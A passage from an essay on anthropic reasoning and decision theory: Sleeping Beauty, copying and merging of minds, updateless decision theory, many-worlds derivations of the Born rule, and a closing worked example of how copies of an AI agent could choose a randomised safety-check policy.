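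One respondent replied that followers of rival decision theories all give a fair coin a probability of 1/2, so probability can't depend much on decision theory. Another trusted her grasp of probability more than her intuitions about which decisions are reasonable, partly because she knew she was motivated to justify some of her decisions.

The principle that beliefs should matter to decisions is reasonable, but it doesn't justify dismissing these puzzles, because the probability that humanity will survive the next thousand years affects what both altruists and egoists should do. The further question of how to divide a given world's probability among its observers might make no difference to decisions.

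Adlam (2024) draws roughly this line in *Against Self-Location*. Suppose you know that the universe contains both you and many Boltzmann brains that are having your exact experiences. If you bet on which you are, you might reasonably ignore the brains' winnings, because they will vanish before they can spend anything. You would then bet as if you were certain not to be one. Adlam concludes that credences about which observer you are only express how much you care about the various observers, and that reason doesn't require any particular set of these credences. On this view, you don't have to believe that you were born near the middle of human history. But Adlam allows that reason may constrain how we divide our credence among whole worlds.

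This describes the two puzzles better than calling them simply ethical. Whether T1 or T2 is true, and how many humans will ever live, are facts about the world as a whole. SIA and SSA disagree about whether your existence and your birth rank are evidence about those facts. A person can decide whose winnings to count without resolving that disagreement.

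## Being copied: what to expect and whose gains to count

Deciding whose gains to count is harder when everyone involved is a future version of you. Suppose a machine is about to copy you, and tomorrow one copy will wake in a red room and the other in a blue one. You know everything that will happen in both rooms, but you may still want to know which colour you will see.

*Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* answers a similar question about a man who is about to divide into two successors, one who will keep his property and one who will lose it. If he had only one successor, he would expect to survive, so it would be odd to expect oblivion because he has two. He can't expect to be both at once either, so he should expect to become one or the other with equal likelihood. The obvious objection is that he isn't ignorant of anything, since the division is deterministic and he knows how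 it works. The paper's reply is that he doesn't know whether he will lose his property, though nothing he could learn beforehand seems able to tell him.

After the division, but before he opens his eyes, he has what Adlam calls pure self-locating uncertainty, because all the people he might be belong to the same possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is is uncertain in a more ordinary way, because she wakes at seven in one possible world and at nine in another.

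*Replication Ethics* (2017) recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is all that matters and that no further fact makes one duplicate him and the other not. He thought he should regard being duplicated as about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, you can stop asking which copy you will be, but you still have to decide how much to care about each.

### A price in chocolate

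Armstrong proposed replacing the question of what to expect with the question of how many chocolate bars your later self would have to receive for you to give up one now. He got the idea when he imagined being one of two identical copies, one of whom was about to be killed. He would give up a chocolate now if the survivor got two afterwards, but he wouldn't do this for a stranger.

The answers work like weights. Suppose you will have three copies, and you would give up a bar tonight only if a particular copy got at least three tomorrow. That copy's weight is 1/3. If all three copies have this weight, you are trading as if you had an equal chance of becoming each of them. But you might be willing to give up a bar for any one of them to get just one. Each weight is then 1, and because the weights add up to 3, they can't be your probabilities of becoming each copy.

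Armstrong admits that generosity can distort the test, because you might like one of the other copies. He suggests a competitive game with chocolate as the prize, so that you want to win it yourself. The game helps only if you already know whose victory would count as yours. One commenter made a similar complaint, asking what "you" and "now" mean in Armstrong's question.

Armstrong thought that asking about decisions instantly solved the Sleeping Beauty problem. Here, he thought, it shows that the difficulty lies in the agent's utility function but doesn't resolve it. In his view, deciding what to expect is the same problem as indexical preference, with time added.

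Dai had raised a case that shows what he meant. If you are going to be tortured in an hour, should you first make as many copies of yourself as you can who won't be tortured? In a milder version, Clara has a painful operation tomorrow morning, which is as bad for her as 12 chocolate bars are good. Tonight she can afford either a painkiller that halves the pain or a machine that makes two copies of her. The copies would spend the morning reading, which is neither good nor bad for them, while the original has the operation.

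| How Clara weighs the people who wake up | Painkiller | Two copies | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an equal chance of becoming each | −6 | −4 | Copies |
| By their average welfare | −6 | −4 | Copies |
| By their total welfare | −6 | −12 | Painkiller |
| Only the person with her original body | −6 | −12 | Painkiller |

With 99 copies instead of two, the first two rows would give −0.12, although someone would still feel all the pain. If a morning of reading were worth 4 bars, adding up welfare would favour copying too, since −12 + 4 + 4 = −4, but because two more people had a pleasant morning.

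Clara can't choose until she knows how much weight to give each of the three people, and this seems to be what she was asking when she wondered whether to expect the pain. She can learn from the test that an equal chance of becoming each copy is only one possible set of weights, but not which set to use.

### Copies who merge again

Merging makes the original question harder to state. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes a woman called Freya who goes to sleep and is copied by a machine. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. Researchers then put both back to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms and merge them. Afterwards, "I was in the green room" is ambiguous unless Freya has an account of personal identity that determines who "I" was.

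She can decide whether to buy chocolate for the copies without settling that. But she has to decide how much a bar is worth if she won't remember eating it, and whether two identical forgotten bars are worth twice as much as one. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) shows how much this matters for Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her implied probability of heads is the p at which she has no preference.

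If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much as one, the heads option is worth 1/2 and the random option is worth p/2 + (1/2)(2p), so p is 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, she cares only about getting at least one. On tails, two independent draws give her at least one piece with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The two options are then equally good when

1/2 = p/2 + (1/2)(2p − p²),

which makes p about 0.382. Someone who thinks the second piece is worth half as much as the first gets about 0.354. Matolcsi concludes that these bets depend on a value judgement about repeated experiences.

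Implied probabilities also depend on how the researchers draw random numbers. If they draw one number for the whole experiment, instead of a new one at each waking, a Beauty who cares only about getting at least one piece has an implied probability of 1/2. Her values and her evidence about the coin are the same as before, so it is hard to regard either 0.382 or 1/2 as her credence.

Yudkowsky devised a more extreme case of copying and merging. You buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If it wins, a machine turns you into a trillion copies for ten seconds and then merges them. While the copies exist, the expected number of winners is a million, compared with about one loser, so if you count people you should be almost certain to find yourself a winner. After the merge, your chance of having won is one in a million again, so you should apparently expect to be a winner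 five seconds after the draw but a loser after fifteen.

Asking what you would pay for the ticket removes part of the puzzle. You can't spend the prize until after the merger, so if you only want the money, the ordinary odds determine the price. If you also value the ten seconds of delight, you have to decide whether a trillion people having the same delight is a trillion times as good as one person having it. Someone who thinks it is could pay a fortune for the ticket, while someone who counts identical experiences once would pay nothing extra for the copies.

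### Whether the problem has only moved

One commenter on Armstrong's proposal objected that UDT uses the term "utility function" in a way most people wouldn't recognise. The commenter had assumed it covered preferences about a person's own future, such as wanting a high chance of getting chocolate. UDT instead requires preferences about the history of the entire universe, including whether an extra copy of you who gets slightly worse chocolate makes you better off. The commenter thought this combined probability and utility into one object that would be very hard to construct. They concluded that UDT mostly hid the problem, and found this ironic because Dai invented it to understand anthropic reasoning. Dai replied that he wasn't hiding this, since he had already said that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones.

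Another critic called the method a "trick" that works for Sleeping Beauty but has no general validity, because every decision problem still has a probability hidden in it. The critic is partly right. Everyone accepts the odds of Beauty's coin toss, so she can calculate what a policy is worth once she knows whose money counts. In Clara's case, there is no coin and the machine is certain to produce all three people, so the only numbers she has to work with are the weights she gives them.

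Those weights need not behave like hidden probabilities, though. In an example from the same discussion, an agent cares about the chocolate it gets in two possible worlds. If it cares about the total, it acts as if each world had a probability of 1/2. If it cares about the product, no probabilities can explain its choices. It prefers one bar in each world (a product of 1) to four bars in one world and none in the other (a product of 0), whichever world has the four. For expected amounts of chocolate to give that ranking, the first world's probability would have to be both below 1/4 and above 3/4.

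The commenter who complained about the rug also thought that some anthropic problems must have definite answers. They argued that if a machine copied you in many experiments, you would observe certain results with some long-run frequency, even if nobody can say in advance what that frequency would be. It might even depend on the thickness of the silicon wafers in the computers running the copies. Dai answered that an outsider can already work out which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what else an experiment could reveal.

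Suppose a machine splits you into a red-room copy and a blue-room copy, then splits every copy the same way nine more times, and keeps them all. Of the resulting 1,024 people, 672 remember between four and six red rooms and one remembers only red, so most have seen red about half the time. But to conclude that you should expect to see red about half the time, you have to give all the copies equal weight.

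Dai also described a game in which remembered frequencies are a bad guide to betting. In each round, the player has the label A and a machine adds two copies, B and C. Before seeing their labels, all three guess "A" or "not A". The machine then makes one more copy of each person, and the new copy gets a cake if that person guessed correctly. Finally, the machine deletes everyone except the original A, who goes on to the next round. This survivor always remembers having been A, yet the group earns two cakes per round if all three guess "not A" and only one if they all guess "A".

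The commenter called it cheating to change a frequency by killing observers. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin and kills you the first time it lands heads, you will only ever remember tails. But before each toss, you should still give heads a probability of one half. The commenter suggested counting everyone who learns a label in Dai's game, which makes the frequency of A one third, but wasn't sure that this was right either.

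The game is less decisive than it looks, because the survivor never gets any cake. If the machine gave the cakes to the people who made the guesses, someone who cared only about the survivor would always guess "A", while someone who added up the cakes would still guess "not A". Their different preferences would lead them to follow different frequencies.

### Preferences that change with what you see

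In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares about its own perceptions, so each copy wants pleasant experiences for itself. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of a particular individual. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anybody who hasn't made the same observation.

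The first and last designs are both unstable. Dai's choice between one unit of pleasure and two showed this for the first. For the last, suppose an agent with that design is about to wake as two copies, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each copy will have a button that gives it one chocolate bar and takes three from the other copy. Before the copying, the agent cares about both copies and wants neither to press. Once a copy sees that its room is red, it no longer cares about the one in the blue room and has a reason to press. If both press, each ends up two bars worse off. The original agent would therefore give up as many as four bars to stop its values from changing.

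The design with a fixed description has no such reason to change itself, but Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter thought a pointer would be enough, just as a computer can store the location of a file without storing its contents. But the same location can hold different files on different computers. After someone is copied, the pointer in each brain would refer to a different person, so the preference would be indexical again.

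UDT avoids the instability because Dai defines its utility function on lists of complete histories, one for each world the agent cares about. A history can include the fact that the red-room copy gets two bars and the blue-room copy gets none, but it doesn't mark either copy as "me". The function can still favour the red-room copy. Dai has stressed that UDT lets an agent value its copies unequally, as long as it keeps the same values whatever it observes.

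Game theorists make a similar choice when they study forgetful players. *Imperfect-Recall Games* distinguishes two measures of an act, its value to the player from that point on and its effect on her expected result at the outset. If she has a 1% chance of reaching a certain decision and a mistake there would cost her £10, the mistake counts as a £10 loss on the first measure and a 10p loss on the second. The paper uses the second, but acknowledges that the first might suit people who care about their current selves. The first also requires beliefs about what to do in situations that the player's own strategy rules out.

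People do seem to have indexical preferences, so choosing a utility function that can't express them doesn't help someone like Clara decide what to do. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, argued that it always makes sense to commit yourself to caring about your copies, and that not doing so is irrational. She compared not committing to hyperbolic discounting, where someone prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. In both cases, different versions of a person disagree, and she thinks a rational person would negotiate a settlement between them.

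The comparison works best for someone who cares about all her copies before the copying starts. A person who cares only about her original body has no disagreement to settle with her later self. Another participant suggested acting in the original's interests when you don't know whether you are the original or a copy. Dai doubted that "the original" is always well defined. The participant answered that you could ask whom your last undisputed predecessor would have chosen as a successor, but that predecessor would have faced Clara's question too.

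Dai weighed freezing a selfish agent's values against undoing the changes in them. Undoing the changes would end the selfishness. An agent of the last design would care about everyone if it returned to the values it had before its first observation. Dai adds that people might instead keep a decision theory they can't fully defend, because they value having one that isn't too alien.

### Where the preferences come from

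*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* is Dai's list of the problems that remained 14 years after he proposed the theory. He writes that treating rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences seems to sidestep the dispute, but he asks whether this is right and where the preferences are supposed to come from. When a reader asked for reasons to think it was wrong, Dai said he knew of no good ones, but that the problem isn't solved until somebody shows which preferences are right or that none are. He added that people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

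He had tried to answer the question himself in 2009. He thought that people had evolved preferences about what they expect to experience because their ancestors had no machines that copy minds. Where those preferences don't determine what to do about copies, he suggested choosing whichever UDT preference would maximise evolutionary success.

However, success depends on which worlds you consider. In worlds where the winning lottery numbers always follow the digits of pi, creatures that expect this will prosper. To dismiss those worlds as unusual, you need to know how much weight each world deserves, which was part of the original question. What counts as success is also unclear. If it means having many descendants, Clara should make as many copies as possible, whether or not they suffer. Dai preferred to measure success by how much of reality an agent controls, but that measure gives Clara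 no obvious answer. Twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

Intuition is another possible source. Dai suggested that someone with strong intuitions about what to believe could adjust her values to fit them, and that someone with strong moral intuitions could adjust her beliefs instead. He had tried both, but found that his intuitions about copying contradicted one another, so he regarded them only as a starting point.

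Chan (2026) starts from how people already care about their own futures. He proposes counting each qualitatively unique perspective once, and caring about it as it would care about its own present and future experiences if it were fully informed. Suppose ten different people are about to merge into one person who will suffer terribly. Adding up welfare after the merger counts one sufferer, but Chan would count all ten people's objections separately, because each of them has that suffering ahead. The proposal also implies that a second copy with the same experiences adds nothing, so anyone who thinks two identical agonies are worse than one will reject it.

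The remaining option is to accept that the weights are arbitrary. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers the view that the probability of a possible world is how much you care about it. He also considers the view that some worlds are more real than others, though which ones are more real then seems arbitrary. Kosoy doesn't expect there to be a single correct set of starting probabilities, since agents with any given set will tend to do well in the worlds to which it gives high probability. She thinks reasonable choices will lead to similar results. Dai said he would find "it's subjective" a pretty unsatisfying answer.

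Matolcsi is more comfortable with it. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he treats his weights on worlds and moments as part of his morality, and hopes to work them out during a long period of reflection in a safer future. He sees no special reason to care most about worlds with simple laws, and finds it about as appealing to favour the most dramatic ones. Since the world he observes looks simple and not very dramatic, he estimates that only about 1% of his influence concerns such alternatives, though he admits his numbers are made up. Postponing the question is reasonable if you can keep your options open, but Clara has to choose by tonight.

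*PSA*, a post from the same year, objects that probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. It also criticizes objective weights based on simplicity, which seem to make people matter more if they are easier to locate in the universe. It suggests dropping weights and adding up every occurrence of an experience across all possible realities, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. The author admits that the total would probably depend on the order of addition. A critic pointed out that counting fails even for a biased coin, which has two possible results with unequal probabilities. The author answered that sums within a universe could give different results different weights, but the proposal doesn't explain where those weights come from.

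## Probability in many-worlds quantum mechanics

Clara had no agreed way to decide how much weight each of her copies should get. A similar problem arises in physics, but there an established theory already provides the weights. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. In 1999, a year before Elga published his paper on Sleeping Beauty, the physicist David Deutsch used the question of how a rational person would bet to try to explain what it could mean to call one of these results more probable than another.

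### Branches and their weights

Suppose a physicist measures a particle's spin, which can come out up or down. Before the measurement, quantum mechanics describes the particle by a state that combines up and down and gives each a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are about 0.816 for up and 0.577 for down, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions countless times, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

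In the usual textbook account, the measurement produces one result at random and the other possibility disappears. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping this step and applying the same deterministic equation to the particle, the apparatus and the physicist. After the measurement, the overall state has two parts. In one the spin is up and the physicist sees "up", and in the other it is down and she sees "down". Through a process called decoherence, contact with the surroundings soon stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, calls each part a world in the sense that Earth and Mars are worlds, because its contents interact strongly with one another and hardly at all with anything else.

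People who hold this view call the squared size of a branch's amplitude its weight. The weights add up to 1, as probabilities do, but it is unclear what they could be probabilities of, since both results happen and the physicist knows it. Adlam and Barandes compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The 43% is only a fraction until somebody picks a marble, and the many-worlds view has no step that corresponds to picking one.

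### Deutsch's game

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, imagines a player who knows a particle's state and will receive a payoff that depends on the result of measuring it. The player accepts all of quantum mechanics except the Born rule and makes no assumptions about probability. The value of the game is the guaranteed payoff he would find as good as playing. Deutsch argues that this value must be the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by the Born rule. The player therefore acts as if he believed the rule, and Deutsch takes this to be what the rule means.

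Suppose the amplitudes are equal and the game, which has value V, pays £10 on up and £4 on down. Deutsch assumes that payoffs add, so if the player must also hand over £14 whatever happens, the game is worth V − 14. The player then loses £4 on up and £10 on down. If the player instead takes the banker's side of the original game, he loses £10 on up and £4 on down, and Deutsch assumes that this side is worth −V. Both games consist of a £4 loss and a £10 loss with equal amplitudes, so they have the same value. Hence V − 14 = −V, and V is £7.

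The last step requires the player not to care which loss goes with which result. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation fails because it includes "hidden probabilistic assumptions". The assumption about the banker is also strong. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) argues that derivations of the Born rule need this sort of additivity.

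### Wallace's axioms

The philosopher David Wallace made the assumptions explicit. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, starts with some axioms about which acts are available. An agent can create branches with any weights she likes, give her future selves any reward, and erase the record of how a reward came about. The other axioms constrain her preferences:

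| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C |
| Diachronic consistency | If her future self in every branch will prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it now |
| Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic differences within the same large-scale state |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't care about extra branching that leaves all her future selves' rewards unchanged |
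| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state an act produces, however she describes the act |
| Continuity | Small enough changes to two acts don't reverse her preference between them |

None of the axioms refers to probability. To see how they work, suppose first that up and down have equal amplitudes. One act gives the agent a reward in the up branch, and another gives her the same reward in the down branch. If her future selves then erase the record of the spin, both acts produce the same physical state, with a rewarded branch and an unrewarded branch of equal weight. By state supervenience, she is indifferent between the two acts followed by erasure. By branching indifference, her future selves don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she doesn't mind it either. So she must be indifferent between the original acts.

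Suppose that up has a weight of 2/3, down has a weight of 1/3, and the reward comes on up. The agent's future self in the up branch could measure a second particle with two equally weighted results. This would split the branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3 and both with the reward. By the same two axioms, she doesn't care whether this happens. If it does, there are three branches of equal weight, two of them rewarded. After erasure, this is the same state as after a single measurement with three equally weighted results and a reward on two of them. So she must value a reward on up exactly as she values a reward on two of three equally weighted results.

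If up has weight 2/3, a bet that gains her £1 on up and loses her £2 otherwise can be treated as a gain of £1 in two equal branches and a loss of £2 in a third. Assuming money has constant value to her, Deutsch's averaging makes the bet worth (1 + 1 − 2)/3 = 0. She therefore regards odds of 2 to 1 as fair, as would someone who thought up had a probability of 2/3. Wallace extends the result to all other weights and proves that the agent must maximise expected utility using the Born weights.

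### Caring about branches

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave the weights a different interpretation in 2004. Baxter (2026) recounts in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* that Greaves accepted that the physicist will have several successors but denied that this makes the physicist uncertain beforehand. On her view, the weights are a caring measure. If up has a weight of 2/3, the physicist should care twice as much about the successor who will see up as about the one who will see down. The physicist accepts a loss of £2 for the successor who sees down in return for a gain of £1 for the one who sees up, though she knows that both will happen.

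These weights work like the ones Clara needed for her copies. But Clara could choose almost any weights, including ones that add up to 3, whereas Wallace's axioms permit only one set. Branching indifference rules out the view that copies' welfare should be added up without weights. On that view, an agent who had just won £10 could double the value of her winnings by measuring another particle and splitting in two.

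Wallace's defence of the axioms doesn't apply to Clara. He grants that it might be callous, but not irrational, to make a copy of yourself, send him to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop him shirking. You and the copy would then want different things, which diachronic consistency forbids. Wallace thinks that people can tolerate an isolated conflict. But quantum branching happens trillions of times a second, and an agent in constant conflict with her successors could never carry out a plan. Clara, by contrast, will use her machine only once. She also knows exactly how many copies it makes, so she could act on a concern for their number.

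### Rival ways to bet

An obvious alternative is to give every branch equal weight. Suppose an agent wins £6 on up and nothing on down, and each result produces one branch. If she counts branches, she values this at £3. If the winner then measures another particle with two results, there are three branches, two of which contain £6, and the value rises to £4. The winner gains nothing from this second measurement, yet the agent would pay up to £1 beforehand to make sure it happened. Wallace points out that she can't combine branch counting with both branching indifference and diachronic consistency.

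His more basic reply is that there is no definite number of branches. A description at one scale might contain 100 branches, and a finer one might divide them into 10,000, in different proportions. There is no sharp point at which further division stops making sense. This reply is strong because nobody can follow a rule that depends on a nonexistent number.

*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues against the many-worlds view on the grounds that someone inside a branch can't detect its amplitude, so a rule that ignores amplitudes might suit Everett's picture better than the Born rule does. Such a rule would predict chaotic results, but experiments show orderly ones. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends branch counting by dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude. The ratios between the numbers of branches with each outcome don't depend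 on an arbitrary choice of scale, and they agree with the Born rule. However, anyone who doubts that amplitude matters will ask why the branches should have equal amplitudes.

David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rule, under which an agent multiplies each branch's weight by her body mass there, because there is more of her in the branches where she is heavier. Suppose two branches have equal weight and one contains a prize of £10. If she weighs 60 kg in both, the prospect is worth £5 to her. If the winner puts on 30 kg, it is worth (90/150) × £10 = £6. So she wants to make the winner overeat and the loser diet, even if neither of them wants to. Wallace rejects the rule because it violates diachronic consistency, but someone who agrees with Hedden that rationality applies to a person only at a single time needs another reason to reject it.

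Huw Price raised the more serious possibility that an agent should treat her successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and not let one suffer badly so that the others can prosper. Wallace replies that she can express most of this concern by assigning much lower utilities to bad outcomes. For example, the agent who cared about the product of the chocolate in two worlds ranks outcomes just as she would by adding the logarithms of the two amounts. She therefore gives the worlds equal weight and values each extra bar less than the one before.

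An agent who refuses to accept terrible suffering in any branch, however small its weight, violates continuity. Wallace thinks no physical agent could draw distinctions that fine. He adds that, with more complicated mathematics, his theorem could allow for infinitely bad outcomes.

### Whether the axioms assume the answer

Mandolesi (2015), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, checked the formal proof, found some problems and suggested corrections. In a 2018 sequel with the same title, he examined the axioms and concluded that the theorem doesn't show that using the Born rule would be rational. He also noted an earlier charge that the argument is circular. Wallace uses decoherence to define the branches, but decoherence never separates them perfectly. To ignore the remaining overlap, we seem to have to assume that small amplitudes don't matter,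 which is part of what Wallace set out to prove.

Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer, that it makes success more likely, requires first explaining what "likely" means. Some branches contain people who always violate the axioms and always prosper. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. A Dutch book argument doesn't help either, because in some branches the bookie spontaneously fails to carry out the plan, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Dismissing those branches because they have tiny weights would again assume that weights are probabilities.

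Wallace had already answered a related complaint by pointing out that good rules mislead some people in an ordinary universe too. Suppose the British government says it watches one person in ten million, chosen at random, and critics say it watches tens of thousands. Anyone who learns she is being watched should believe the critics, even though five or six people will be mistaken if the government is honest. This is a fair reply to the idea that a rational rule can't mislead anyone. But we can ignore those five or six people only because they are so few, and we can't dismiss misled observers in many-worlds for that reason because branches can't be compared by number.

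Wallace's comparison with ordinary decision theory is more effective. Someone who gives an apparently fair coin a 99% chance of landing heads doesn't violate any of that theory's axioms. Most philosophers simply add a principle that credences should match known objective probabilities. Wallace derives the corresponding principle for branches, so a critic who demands a deeper justification from him should demand one from everybody. Even so, his theorem can persuade only people who accept its axioms, and DiGiovanni, in defending updating, denies that an agent needs the most important one, diachronic consistency.

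### Betting and experimental evidence

An account of how to bet in many-worlds quantum mechanics must also explain how experiments support the theory. In 2009 the physicist Adrian Kent argued that many-worlds accounts of scientific confirmation are inadequate. Suppose that physicists measure 100 particles, each with a weight of 2/3 on up. Fewer than 3% of the possible sequences of results contain 60 or more ups, but those sequences have over 90% of the total weight. If only one sequence occurs, the physicists should expect it to be one of these, and finding one supports the theory. On the many-worlds view, every sequence occurs. If the weights measure only how much a physicist should care about each successor, it isn't clear why her own results should count as evidence for those weights.

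Wallace deliberately leaves this question out of his proof. Greaves argued in 2007 that the evidence can support the theory even if nobody is uncertain before a measurement, using an account of confirmation based on decision theory. Baxter notes an objection by Dawid and Thébault, who think more is needed to connect the weights rational agents use with the statistics experiments produce.

Baxter's own solution is to add the Born rule as a law about the records a person's successors will have, instead of trying to derive it. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 chance. Baxter admits that the players are different people before the deal, whereas all the successors continue the same person. He thinks the law doesn't require the successors to start out as different people, and that theories with a single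 outcome also have to postulate their probabilities.

Adlam and Barandes had already argued against such a law. The basic laws of the many-worlds view describe a single state for the whole universe and don't mention branches or observers, which emerge from that state. Similarly, they say, someone who has derived tables from a theory of chemistry can't then add an axiom that the tables are yellow. Baxter's law would at least explain what the probabilities are about, but accepting it means giving up Deutsch's hope of deriving them from rational choice alone.

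Wallace now puts more weight on the success of quantum mechanics as a whole. He argues that no known alternative reproduces its full range of predictions, and that philosophers should be slow to reject a successful theory because it conflicts with their views about probability. But most of those predictions are probabilities that come from the Born rule, so their success supports the many-worlds view only if that view can account for the rule.

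Whatever the outcome of this dispute, physicists can check proposed weights against experiment. They have used the Born rule since 1926, and axioms that led to different weights would conflict with their laboratory records. No experiment could test Clara's weights, because each of her copies would report waking up as herself, whatever weight Clara had given her. Repeating Beauty's experiment wouldn't show whether halfers or thirders are right, since both predict the same numbers of heads and wakings. However, Deutsch and Wallace knew which weights they needed, so their success in finding axioms that lead to them is less impressive than a correct prediction would have been.

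### Sleeping Beauty with a quantum coin

If the many-worlds view is right and the researchers use a quantum measurement as their coin, heads and tails both happen. In 2007 the philosopher Peter Lewis argued that Beauty must therefore be a halfer. As Zhang recounts the argument, Lewis replaced the two wakings on tails with a second quantum toss that determines which day she wakes. On the many-worlds view, she still wakes on both days, but in different branches. In this two-toss version, heads has a probability of 1/2. Lewis considered it equivalent to the original experiment, so he concluded that the answer there must also be 1/2. But he preferred 1/3 for an ordinary coin, and he considered the mismatch a problem for the many-worlds view.

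Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Lev Vaidman replied in 2013 that the second toss changes the weights:

| Waking | Weight of its branch with one toss | Weight of its branch with a second toss on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share of the total that belongs to heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With one toss, the Monday and Tuesday wakings on tails are in the same branch, and each has that branch's full weight, so the heads waking has a third of the total weight. *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014) calls the weight a world's "measure of existence" and considers this an elegant resolution of the whole controversy. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* also defends 1/3, partly by imagining that Beauty repeats the experiment every week for 100 years. A third of her 7,827 wakings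 follow heads.

In 2026 Zhang defended the many-worlds view by arguing for 1/2 instead of 1/3. Zhang objects that the calculation behind 1/3 normalises the weights twice. They already add up to 1 across the two branches, and one toss causes only one split, so the Born rule gives heads 1/2. Zhang thinks that 1/2 is also right for an ordinary coin, which removes the mismatch between the quantum and ordinary cases. Walleghem, who defended 1/3 in the same year, mentions only that giving equal credence to all one's duplicates causes difficulties in many-worlds theory.

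Zhang also discusses a variation by Michael Titelbaum in which a friend rolls a die. The friend shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday if the roll is odd, and reverses the order if it is even. She sees a paper only if she is awake. If she sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, which leaves three equally likely combinations of coin and die, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Seeing blue also gives 1/3. Titelbaum infers that her credence should have been 1/3 before she looked.

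Zhang accepts both results but rejects the inference, because Beauty sees both colours if the coin lands tails, so the two cases overlap. But then she wakes with a credence of 1/2, knowing that she is about to see a colour and that either colour will change her credence to 1/3. The halfer in Conitzer's case with two coins is in the same awkward position. Darren Bradley avoids this by treating the colour she sees as randomly selected from those she will see, which keeps her credence at 1/2. Alastair Wilson has objected that this works only for a quantum coin.

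The Born rule can't settle the dispute between thirders and halfers, because it assigns weights to branches, and both sides agree that heads and tails have 1/2 each. Thirders give each tails waking the full weight of its branch, while halfers divide that weight between the two wakings. They disagree in the same way about an ordinary coin. Either answer is therefore consistent with the many-worlds view, unless Lewis is right that waking twice in one branch is equivalent to waking once in each of two branches.

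The two arrangements can lead Beauty to bet differently. Suppose she again buys coupons that cost x and pay £1 on tails, and cares about the total money in each branch, weighted by the Born rule. With one toss, she buys two coupons in the tails branch and pays up to 67p for each, as she did with an ordinary coin. With a second toss, she buys only one coupon in each branch. Her policy is then worth (1/2)(−x) + (1/4)(1 − x) + (1/4)(1 − x), so she pays at most 50p for each coupon.

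## Whether an AI system could reuse the method

People worked out the policies in the earlier cases by hand, one puzzle at a time. An AI system that kept meeting such cases could follow the method as a procedure:

1. List the possible worlds and give each a prior probability.
2. In each world, find every point where the system makes the same decision.
3. Decide how good each whole world would be under each policy.
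4. Choose the policy with the highest expected value, and follow it without revising the prior.

Suppose a company will run an AI agent for one day. Its server starts one copy if the day is quiet and nine if it is busy. Quiet and busy days are equally likely. The copies can't communicate or tell what kind of day it is. Each can spend £3 on a safety check, which is useless on a quiet day. If an engineer asks a copy how likely the day is to be busy, the answer is 1/2 under SSA and 9/10 under SIA.

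The company doesn't need either figure. If each check on a busy day saves a different customer £5, always checking is worth (1/2)(−3) + (1/2)(9)(5 − 3) = £7.50. But suppose all the copies guard one database, and the company loses £20 on a busy day unless at least one copy checks it. Always checking is then worth (1/2)(−3) + (1/2)(20 − 27) = −£5. Like the absent-minded driver, the copies do best by randomising. If each checks with probability 0.2, the policy is worth about £5.66.

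The calculation is simple once the engineer has described the problem. In other cases, an AI might lack some of the inputs:

| Input | What an AI could compute | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds and their prior | What follows from a stated prior | The prior itself, if no coin or record provides one |
| Points where it makes the same decision | Exact copies with the same input | A rule for systems that are only similar |
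| Value of each world | Totals or averages of stated gains | Whose gains count, and how |
| Best policy | An exact answer in small problems, often a good one in large ones | Enough computing time, since the general problem is NP-hard |

An AI is better placed than a person to find its linked decisions. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, as Dai notes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Such an agent can treat the links between its decisions and those of others as a mathematical question. People cannot read themselves this way. A language model may not be able to either, but the company that runs it can count its copies and compare their instructions.

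### Tests, private data and teams

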